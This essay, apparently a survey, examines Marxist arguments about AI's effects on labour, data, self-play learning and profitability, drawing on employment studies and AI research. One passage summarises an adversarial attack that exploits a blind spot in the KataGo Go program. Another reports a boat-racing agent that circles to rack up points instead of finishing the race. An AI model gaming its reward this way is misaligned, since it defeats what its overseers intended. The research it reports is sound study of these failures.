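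Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff expect AI to enlarge the surplus population. In *Secular Immiseration*, Moraitis also starts from Marx's account of machinery and surplus populations, and argues that capital's use of machines makes employment permanently insecure.

AI can continue to depend on human workers and still put many of them out of work. If a call centre keeps ten of its hundred workers, it still depends on labour, but ninety people have lost their jobs. Evidence that AI needs some human work therefore doesn't show that the economy needs as much human work as before.

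The third prediction is that job growth will stay weak for reasons that have little to do with automation. In *Automation and the Future of Work*, the economic historian Aaron Benanav disputes what he calls the automation discourse, which starts with the claim that machines are already displacing workers. He points out that many fast-food workers in Europe work alongside touchscreens and often earn more than Americans in the same job.

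Benanav accepts that machines destroy particular jobs, but he doesn't think they are doing so faster than they used to. Employment in an industry grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of output per worker. If output grows by 5% a year and output per worker by 4%, employment grows by about 1%. If the two rates fall to 1% and 2%, employment shrinks by about 1% a year, even though productivity is growing only half as fast as before. Benanav thinks something like this happened to manufacturing as the world built more factories than it could profitably use, an argument he takes from the historian Robert Brenner. Most people who lose such jobs can't afford to stay unemployed, so they take insecure work in services.

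Jason E. Smith similarly argues in *Smart Machines and Service Work* (2020) that much service work, like the stone-breaking Marx described, is so badly paid that employers have little reason to automate it.

Matthew Cole criticised both writers in 2025. In a passage that Pasquinelli quotes, he says they replace technological determinism with "economic determinism" and neglect class struggle. Cole thinks that the decline of manufacturing made services more dynamic and led to new forms of automation, including AI. He prefers a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which automation has three effects. If a bank automates part of its lending, it needs fewer clerks for that work (displacement). Loans become cheaper, so more people apply and the bank needs more staff for the work it has not automated (productivity). The bank may also create new jobs, such as checking the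 software's decisions (reinstatement).

Cole is right that slow growth can't determine in advance what a new technology will do. Benanav and Smith wrote their books before ChatGPT, and weak productivity growth up to 2020 is poor evidence about machines that companies built afterwards. His charge that they neglect class struggle is less convincing. *Repoliticising the future of work* credits both with treating work as something people can decide about collectively, whereas automation theorists leave it to technocrats. Sublation Magazine instead criticises Benanav for giving no structural explanation of why capitalism can't overcome its stagnation. Cole's preferred model doesn't predict the outcome either, because it includes three effects but doesn't specify which will be largest.

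### The people who train the models

The best-known example of human work behind AI is ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images that researchers used to train and compare image-recognition programs. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues published the first version in 2009. They had the pictures labelled through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a few cents each. Jeff Bezos called the service "artificial artificial intelligence", because a customer's program could send it a task and get back a person's answer. According to Li, nearly 50,000 people in 167 countries worked on ImageNet. Crawford reports in *Atlas of AI* that they sorted an average of fifty images a minute.

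At that speed, one person would need about 4,700 hours, or a little over two years of full-time work, to look at 14 million images once. The true total was many times larger, because several people checked each image and the team discarded many more images than it kept. That was still a modest amount of labour for a dataset that laboratories around the world used for a decade.

In 2018 Kotaro Hara and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tasks done by 2,676 workers on Mechanical Turk. They counted time spent looking for tasks, and time spent on work that customers refused to pay for, as working time. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the American federal minimum wage of $7.25.

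Language models created a demand for more disturbing work. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya to label passages describing child sexual abuse, murder and torture, so that it could train a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT. The workers, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover its other costs. The difference shows that OpenAI could have paid the workers several times as much without changing its own product, although those other costs mean it is not a measure of surplus value.

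The contracts were worth about $200,000. At $12.50 an hour, this would buy 16,000 hours, or roughly eight years of work for one person. OpenAI depended on these workers because it could not have released ChatGPT in the same form without a filter. But it needed very few of them and could easily replace them, so they had little power over their pay.

James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant describe many more such jobs in *Feeding the Machine* (2024), which draws on hundreds of interviews and more than a decade of fieldwork. They follow a woman in Gulu, in northern Uganda, who spends her shifts watching video of drivers for signs that they are falling asleep. They also follow a technician at a data centre in Iceland and an Amazon warehouse worker in England. The book is good evidence of what the work is like and how managers control it. But interviews can't show whether the amount of human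 work behind each AI system is rising or falling, which is what the first two predictions are about.

Foster writes that 94% of new American jobs between 2005 and 2015 were "alternative work", a figure that seems to show the scale of insecure work. The category included temporary staff and independent contractors of all kinds, few of whom labelled data. Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger, the economists behind the figure, also concluded in 2019 that alternative work had grown much less than they first thought.

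By 2025 AI models could label ordinary pictures and text well, so companies turned to specialists, whom they paid to write difficult problems and rules for grading the answers. They also paid for training environments, such as a copy of an accounting program in which a model completes a task and software checks the result. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than a hundred former investment bankers $150 an hour to help train its AI to build financial models. A month earlier, Elon Musk's company xAI had laid off about 500 general annotators while planning to hire many more specialists, according to Business Insider.

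Mercor, a company that recruits such experts, said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 of them and paid them over $1.5 million a day in total, at an average of about $85 an hour. That is far more than workers in Kenya earn. But at that rate, $1.5 million pays for only about 17,600 hours of work, or about 35 minutes a day per expert. Most of them must therefore have had other work or no work on most days.

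AI companies still pay experts to help train their models, and the experts' wages suggest that depending on people has become more expensive. This is evidence that AI needs human workers now, but not that it always will. Once an expert has written a problem, a model can attempt it thousands of times, and some systems train without human examples. The 500 annotators at xAI were also part of the living labour behind an AI system, and the company laid them off when it decided it needed other workers more.

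### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on the jobs AI may be replacing comes from the American payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. They ranked occupations by how much a language model could help with or take over their tasks, and divided them into five groups from least to most exposed.

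Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, while employment in the other three groups rose by about 10%. Employment in the exposed groups is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 against 110, if both started at 100). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

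The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use the chatbot Claude to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with tasks. This fits the surplus-population prediction, although the people affected are mostly trying to get hired.

The prediction fits the workforce as a whole less well. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large loss for them hardly changes the total. These figures don't refute Dyer-Witheford, who says the process could take centuries.

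Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their results are descriptive and don't prove that AI caused the gap. When they compare only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, employment of young workers grew by about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed. When they also account for interest rates, remote work and how many people in each occupation went to college, the difference falls to 8 points. The margin of error then runs from about 19 points less growth to 3 points more, so the data can't rule out that exposure made no difference.

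Most of that change comes from the adjustment for education, which is hard to interpret. Something other than AI may have hurt jobs that require a degree. But language models are particularly good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's real effect.

Remote work is the main rival explanation. The economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. Firms may be reluctant to hire beginners for remote jobs, where nobody sits beside them to teach them. Remote work explains the start of the decline better than its later course. In the payroll data, adjusting for remote work alone only reduces the gap from 18 points to 15, and the gap was still growing in mid-2026.

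Other studies find less evidence of an effect on young workers. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found no statistically significant link between exposure to AI and the employment of people in their twenties, and thought the recession mattered more. A study of 110 economies found that vacancies in exposed occupations had fallen since ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors than for senior staff.

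The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young Americans with and without a degree. It doubts that AI is the main cause, since those without a degree are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. These findings favour Benanav and Smith, who would expect a weak economy to hurt both groups. They can't rule out a smaller, additional effect of AI, because an unemployment rate covers people in every kind of occupation and leaves out those who have settled for a worse job.

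Benanav would look for those people among the underemployed. *The Capability Transfer (2026)* cites figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for the second quarter of 2026, when 5.6% of recent graduates were unemployed and 42% were underemployed, meaning they had jobs that don't usually require a degree. The underemployment rate was already above 40% in the early 2010s, before chatbots could have been the cause, so it is weaker support for Benanav than it looks. It supports the view that graduates' troubles are old, but tells us little about what AI has added.

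In the summer of 2026, Rost and Stephany also asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine that they needed extra capacity for a long time. Some read that the tasks were standardised, others that the tasks required judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. Managers were assigned a version at random, so the difference in tasks must have caused the difference in answers. However, the decision was imaginary, and managers may act differently when they have a budget to meet.

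Before the experiment, the managers said they expected AI to lead them to hire fewer beginners over the next two years and, to a lesser extent, fewer experienced workers. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced staff to supervise the AI, which resembles the reinstatement effect. These managers did not expect that effect to be large enough to prevent a fall in hiring.

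### Twice as much code

AI has changed programming most visibly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they are added to the product. The data cover 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

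Developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they began using it with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. If that is right and pull requests are a fair measure, each one took about a third less labour than before.

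The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other statistical methods gave smaller effects. The company also set no limit on what developers could spend on AI, and He and colleagues think the company's results are closer to an upper bound than an average. The number of pull requests does not measure how useful the code was, although the changes got larger and the share that developers later had to undo did not rise.

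The purchase still looks like a bargain by Marx's test for installing a machine. In April 2026 the company spent $856 per developer on its main AI coding tool, or about $10,000 a year at that rate. Employing a developer costs several times as much, so the tool would pay for itself even if it saved far less than a third of the work.

A gain of 46% in less than a year counts against Benanav and Smith, as far as one company's results can, because they describe an economy in which technology improves too slowly to explain the loss of jobs. But the company did not get rid of its developers. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number per developer doubled, so the number of people who submitted code must have grown by about half. Some of them may have been managers, whose output rose the most after they started to use AI. Benanav's own arithmetic allows for this,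 since a firm needs fewer workers only if output per worker grows faster than total output. A company that could not sell more software would have had a reason to cut jobs.

Code review shows most clearly how a firm can need more human labour while depending on it less. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. But the total grew so much that people still reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before. Pasquinelli could cite this increase in human reviews, while Dyer-Witheford could cite the fall in the share that people reviewed.

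Much of the extra human review was also superficial. Reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, as before, but the share that received a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. People would have had to review about 30% more pull requests than they did to keep checking 89% of the code. The company let software check the rest, so its need for human review depended partly on how much code it was willing to accept without it.

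## Self-play and the claim that machine learning imitates labour

Everyone in this dispute accepts that AI systems take human work to build. That alone does not limit what the systems can do, just as a crane can lift more than any of its builders can. Some Marxists go further and hold that machine learning only captures and reproduces patterns of human work and culture. This labour-imitation view implies that a system might work faster and more cheaply than people do, but could not find a way of doing the work that nobody had found before.

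Pasquinelli comes close to this view at the end of *The Eye of the Master*. He writes that a machine's design and a statistical model both rest on "the imitation of an external configuration of space, time, relations, and operations", and that this holds for any machine learning algorithm. His examples include transformers and Bayesian networks, which normally learn from data somebody has collected.

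Reinforcement learning fits this description less easily. The program tries different actions and receives a score, so it can learn without examples of good work. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, the program also acts as its own opponent.

### Learning Go from the rules

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, to imitate expert players by predicting their moves, and then improved it through games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, presented AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. This version was trained without human games.

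Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of who will win, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The network starts with random weights, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move, a search program explores how the game might continue 1,600 times in about 0.4 seconds. Each time, it follows moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried, until it reaches a position it has not examined. It then uses the network's estimate of that position to update its ratings of the moves that led there. The program explores good moves more often, and each move's share of the 1,600 explorations becomes its new probability, π. If the network gave a move a 10% probability but the search explored it 1,200 times, the new probability is 75%.

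The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner, z, which is 1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large if the network misjudged who would win. The second, summed over all moves, is large if the network gave a low probability to moves that the search preferred. The last term discourages extreme weights. In the example, training pushes the network's 10% towards 75%. The improved network then guides the next searches, which produce better games to learn from.

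AlphaGo Zero's network learns to imitate the program's own search, a calculation that no person carried out. The program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and at the end of the three days it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

The 100–0 score is less informative than it looks, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points to its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. A player 1,200 points stronger should win about 999 games in 1,000, so the new design alone could have produced nearly the same score.

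They also ran a better comparison, training a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. Yet the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within its first day of training, which suggests that playing well is not the same as reproducing what experts do.

However, the human-trained network had learned from amateur games, and might have been stronger if trained on professional ones. Silver and colleagues also write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who would win professional games, but the prediction errors they report for the two networks show the opposite.

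A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and then played AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. Master used the same learning method but started from human games and used some hand-designed features. AlphaGo Zero, which started without human games, won by 89 games to 11.

AlphaGo Zero also learned in an unusual order. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, a simple way of chasing stones across the board, but the program learned to use them only late in its training. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later favoured variations that nobody had known.

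DeepMind then applied the method to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that its program AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours of starting from random play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* later found that the program's network represented many human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. Resemblance to human play is therefore not enough to show imitation, because some patterns in human chess come from the game itself and a program can find them without copying anyone.

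### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

If AlphaZero knows things about chess that people don't, people might be able to learn them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in the network, meaning patterns in its internal activity that accompanied particular plans. They kept the concepts that another program could learn from examples and that contained information missing from human games. Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

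In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move, then retreats. The pawn move weakens the black king, so White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still be better off. The grandmaster chose a more natural bishop move, but called AlphaZero's idea "clever" after seeing it.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
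| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages come from small numbers of puzzles. Three players had 12 puzzles in each round and the fourth had 16. Together they solved 13 of 52 in the first round and 24 of 52 in the second. Nobody solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between, so some of the gain could come from practice or from easier puzzles in the second round. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. One grandmaster failed to learn a concept that involved playing for space instead of winning back a pawn, even though he had found the right move in the first round.

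The study is therefore weak evidence about how well people can learn from AlphaZero. It is better evidence that the program's play contains ideas that did not come from people, because strong grandmasters missed three quarters of its moves at first and described some as new or unnatural.

Programs of this kind also have surprising weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find mistakes in KataGo, a very strong Go program that learns mainly from self-play. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring, which KataGo rates as safe until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, learned the method and used it to beat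 a top program without computer help. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in 2024, and newly trained attackers defeated all three.

So a program can beat every human champion and still get something basic about Go wrong. This should make people cautious about calling such programs generally intelligent, but it doesn't support the labour-imitation view. An experienced player would normally see that the ring was in danger, so a faithful copy of human play would be unlikely to have this weakness.

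### From games to mathematics

In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that their method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". They hoped that similar techniques would help with problems such as protein folding. But Go is unusually well suited to the method because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and determine who has won. AlphaZero also had to learn each game separately, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

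Language models have a much wider range, and since 2024 companies have trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematical problems with known answers. A well-documented example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so nobody has to show the model how to reason. Training then makes solutions that scored above the average for that problem more likely, and those that scored below it less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right answer scores 0.75 above it and a wrong one 0.25 below.

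DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training. The model learned to write longer solutions and check its own steps. Its writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek used some carefully prepared examples to help train the final model, R1.

*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, removes the human-written problems too. A language model invents small programming tasks, such as predicting what a program will print, and then tries to solve them. Running the program shows whether the answer is right. The model also earns points for inventing tasks that are difficult but possible. A task it solves in a quarter of its attempts earns 0.75 points, while one it always or never solves earns nothing. The training raised a small model's average score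 in programming and mathematics by about ten percentage points, and the model did slightly better than similar models trained on thousands of problems that people had selected.

However, both models had already learned from a huge amount of human writing, and may have learned to reason from it. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this possibility in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the original models solved more when allowed many attempts, up to hundreds per problem.

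Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate on A to 90% but lowers its rate on B to zero. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. Yet given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would never solve B. Training has made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

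This is the best experimental support for the labour-imitation view, and the scoring method helps explain the result. If every attempt at a problem fails, each one scores zero, which is also the average, so the model learns nothing from them. The model has to succeed occasionally before training can make success more common.

But the argument can't rest only on the original model's ability to produce the answer. An untrained Go network gives every legal move some chance, so it could play a brilliant game by luck, but it would be odd to conclude that AlphaGo Zero's training added nothing. Yue and colleagues' result is interesting because a few hundred attempts are practical, unlike waiting for a random Go player to beat Lee Sedol. The result may also depend on how long training lasts. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for longer on a wider range of tasks,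 and it solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt.

AlphaProof, which DeepMind described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), is the clearest case in mathematics of a program going beyond its examples. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. DeepMind first trained it on code, mathematical text and human-written Lean proofs. Another model then turned about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three problems, including one that only five of the more than 600 contestants solved. People had to translate the contest problems into Lean first, and the program took much longer than contestants are allowed.

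Results from 2026 are more impressive, but outsiders know less about the training behind them. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems compiled by the research institute Epoch AI. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). People already knew the answers to these problems, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can find new mathematics. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) bear on that question more directly. An unreleased model wrote them, and many include proofs in Lean. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians will need time to judge how many are new and interesting. A correct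 proof of something nobody had proved before can't be a copy of a human proof, although it would still use definitions and theorems that people wrote.

Another test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The best AI model scored 0.5% in the spring of 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with software that included memory features designed by OpenAI, so some of that result is due to the engineers who built them.

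These scores make it hard to argue that language models can handle only tasks they have already seen people do. But we can't tell from the scores how much Astra relied on human examples, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data and developers can train a model on games that resemble those in the test. Astra can do far more than AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero remains better evidence against the labour-imitation view because we know what it learned from.

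### What people still supply

A Marxist can reply that self-play depends on people too. Silver and colleagues list the human knowledge used in AlphaGo Zero: the rules of Go, a scoring method, a network structure that matches the grid of the board, and the fact that a position stays equivalent when the board is rotated or reflected. People also designed the network and the learning method. For language models, companies pay specialists to write problems and build the environments in which models practise.

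These facts support the claim that AI is a product of labour. But the rules of Go fit on a page or two, and they don't tell anyone how to play well. People took centuries to work that out, and AlphaGo Zero learned it without their games, so its skill didn't come from imitating theirs.

Pasquinelli holds that machine learning can't creatively break the rules it is based on, so he might also say that AlphaGo Zero never changed the rules of Go. Lee Sedol didn't change them either, and if creativity required that, most human champions would not have been creative. AlphaGo Zero was creative if finding a new strategy within the rules is enough.

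The need for a test limits where this kind of training works. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but it can't reliably check whether a novel is good or whether a new law will reduce poverty. Models can grade such work, but they have mostly learned what counts as good from human judgement. So the Marxist reply gives a reason to expect uneven progress, with faster gains in programming and mathematics than in teaching or care work.

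Writing the test doesn't give people full control over what the program learns, either. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. People had chosen the scoring rule, but it rewarded behaviour that nobody wanted.

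The stronger reply is that the models with the widest range started from human writing. AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples but could only play Go. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Absolute Zero and AlphaProof worked on a greater variety of problems, but all three began with models trained on human-written text or code. Pasquinelli can therefore say that general abilities have so far depended on the collective knowledge that companies gathered from the public.

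This is a good argument about who should benefit from AI, but a weaker one about how capable AI can become, because a system that starts from human work can still surpass it. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol first learned from human games. Mathematicians also learn from what others wrote before they prove anything new.

### Synthetic data and model collapse

Steinhoff expects, for Marxist reasons, that companies will need less data from people. In *Toward a Political Economy of Synthetic Data* (2022), he observes that critics of the technology industry have focused on surveillance, which companies use to capture data about what people do. The public and regulators resist surveillance, so companies have started to generate artificial data instead. For example, a developer of self-driving cars can simulate a street. The simulation already records which shapes are pedestrians, so no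 one has to film people or label the images.

Steinhoff connects this to a tendency in capitalism to make the whole process of production and sale less dependent on people. He thinks synthetic data helps automate the production of automation technologies. This idea is close to Pasquinelli's "automation of automation", but Pasquinelli draws the opposite conclusion about AI's need for people.

Pasquinelli bases much of this conclusion on model collapse, which he calls an intrinsic limit of AI. He suggests that the release of ChatGPT could divide cultural history in two, because later text may contain AI output. Writing from before the release would become scarce and valuable. Foster goes further in the essay that Janata Weekly reprinted. He compares AI to King Erysichthon, who eats himself in a myth told by Ovid, and says that AI systems "will end up consuming themselves".

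The main evidence comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a 2024 *Nature* article by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated this for several generations. In one example, a passage that began with medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours by the ninth generation.

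When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare things disappear first. If 1% of texts mention a rare bird and each model learns from 100 texts written by the previous one, the chance that none of the 100 mentions the bird is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once one model misses the bird, later models have no way to learn about it. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain many things much rarer than one in a hundred.

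In this experiment, however, each generation's text replaced the original. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in every round, the models got only slightly worse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, compares replacing old data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model that can be solved exactly, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replaces old. If synthetic data is added to everything that came before, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first generation. Experiments with models that generate text, images and molecules showed the same contrast.

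Companies already have large collections of older human writing and have no reason to delete them, so their situation is closer to the second case. That makes Foster's prediction unlikely. But Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argued in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Companies therefore have to filter what they collect, and Pasquinelli is probably right that text known to be written by humans will become more valuable.

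Model collapse also doesn't happen every time a model learns from its own output. AlphaGo Zero learned from 29 million games against itself, and it improved. In Shumailov's experiment, each model copied the previous one, including its mistakes. In AlphaGo Zero, the search found better moves than the network had proposed, and the rules of Go determined who had won. In mathematics, developers can similarly use a proof checker to train a model only on correct proofs. Essays and news reports have no comparable check, so models trained on their own essays or reports lack this protection.

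Pasquinelli is more convincing when he says that models need fresh data to keep up with how people live. Self-play can't reveal who won an election or how teenagers talk this year. Weather stations and cameras can supply some new information without anyone writing it down, and a model can retrieve the rest online. But journalists, scientists and forum users wrote much of that online material, often without payment from the company that uses it.

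## Profitability, speculation and the AI investment boom

AI companies often pay nothing for the writing they train on, but they spend heavily on chips and buildings. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). People in the industry call them hyperscalers because they run the largest networks of data centres. Many Marxists think the boom results from capitalism's difficulties with profit. Some think companies make too little profit, while others think the biggest companies make more than they can find a use for.

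### The rate of profit

Marx measures profitability by dividing the surplus value that workers produce (s) by the capital their employer lays out, which is the sum of constant capital (c) and variable capital (v):

rate of profit = s / (c + v)

Suppose a firm spends £50 million a year on machines and materials and £50 million on wages, and its workers produce £50 million of surplus value. Its rate of profit is 50/(50 + 50), or 50%. The table shows what happens if the firm automates and conditions then change in its favour.

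| | c | v | s | Rate of profit, s/(c + v) | Rate of exploitation, s/v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 100% |
| More machines | 150 | 50 | 50 | 25% | 100% |
| More surplus value | 150 | 50 | 75 | 37.5% | 150% |
| Cheaper machines | 100 | 50 | 75 | 50% | 150% |

The fall from 50% to 25% illustrates what Marx calls the tendency of the rate of profit to fall. Surplus value can then rise to £75 million if people work harder or their necessities get cheaper. If machines also get cheaper, the rate can return to 50%. Marx discusses both changes in *Capital Volume Three* as influences that counteract the fall. Whether profitability will fall depends on whether such influences are strong enough to offset the tendency, which can't be determined from the formula alone.

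The Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio made a more basic objection in 1961. He proved that if real wages stay the same, a technique that cuts a firm's costs at current prices can't lower the general rate of profit once other firms adopt it. Some Marxists reject the way he calculates prices.

In his lecture, Pasquinelli uses the formula to describe a cycle in which AI replaces workers and the rate of profit falls, then new jobs raise it again, until AI products saturate the market. He also mistakenly equates the rate of profit with the rate of exploitation. The second row of the table shows that the rate of profit can halve while the rate of exploitation stays the same.

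Data centres are constant capital, and they may get cheaper to use. Meta told investors in October 2026 that it expected to make its AI model Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. But cheaper equipment can hurt a company that has already bought its own. A company that paid £150 million for its machines has to compete with the lower costs of a rival that can now buy them for £100 million.

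### An escape from low profits

Robert Brenner, whose argument about surplus factories Benanav uses, calls the period since the early 1970s a long downturn. German and Japanese manufacturers took customers from American ones, but many American firms stayed in business because they had already paid for their factories. Too many factories then competed to sell similar goods, which kept profits low. In *The Boom and the Bubble* (2002), Brenner argued that rising share prices in the 1990s made it easy for companies to raise money, and that companies invested more than demand justified. On this view, the AI boom looks similar.

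The economist Michael Roberts relies more on Marx's formula than Brenner does. In *Just one big trade*, Roberts (2026) reports that American investment in information technology (IT) equipment grew by 11% a year over the previous three years and investment in software by 8%, while investment in the rest of the economy shrank by 1.6% a year. This could mean that capital was leaving industries with poor profits. It could also mean that investors expected unusually high profits from AI, and that data centre builders drove up the price of credit and electricity for everyone else.

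The timing favours the second reading. A downturn that began in the early 1970s can't by itself explain a boom that began around 2023. Roberts finds in *Global profits* that corporate profits in the major economies grew by 3.9% a year in the 2010s and 7.7% a year in the first half of the 2020s. If companies invest in AI to escape low profits, they had a stronger motive in the 2010s, when borrowing was also cheaper.

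Roberts's figures measure how fast profits grew, not the rate of profit. If profits double from £10 million to £20 million while capital grows from £100 million to £250 million, the rate falls from 10% to 8%. So low profitability may have continued, but showing this would require figures on capital.

The companies that build the data centres were themselves profitable. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that seven large American technology companies, including the four hyperscalers, made a combined net profit of $141.6 billion on revenue of $645 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 22%. A defender of the low-profit explanation therefore has to show that poor returns elsewhere pushed other investors' money towards these companies.

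### More profit than they can invest

Foster's theory of monopoly-finance capital starts from the opposite problem. In *Monopoly Capital* (1966), the American Marxists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy argued that giant companies face too little competition to force down their prices, so their surplus grows faster than the opportunities to invest it profitably. They held that an epoch-making innovation such as the railway can absorb the surplus for a time. Later writers in this tradition added that much of it flows into finance.

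Queen's University's *The AI bubble isn't new* draws on the early twentieth-century Marxist economist Rosa Luxemburg and the geographer David Harvey. It similarly argues that when capital runs out of productive outlets, it moves abroad or into speculation, and it treats the AI boom as an example of speculation.

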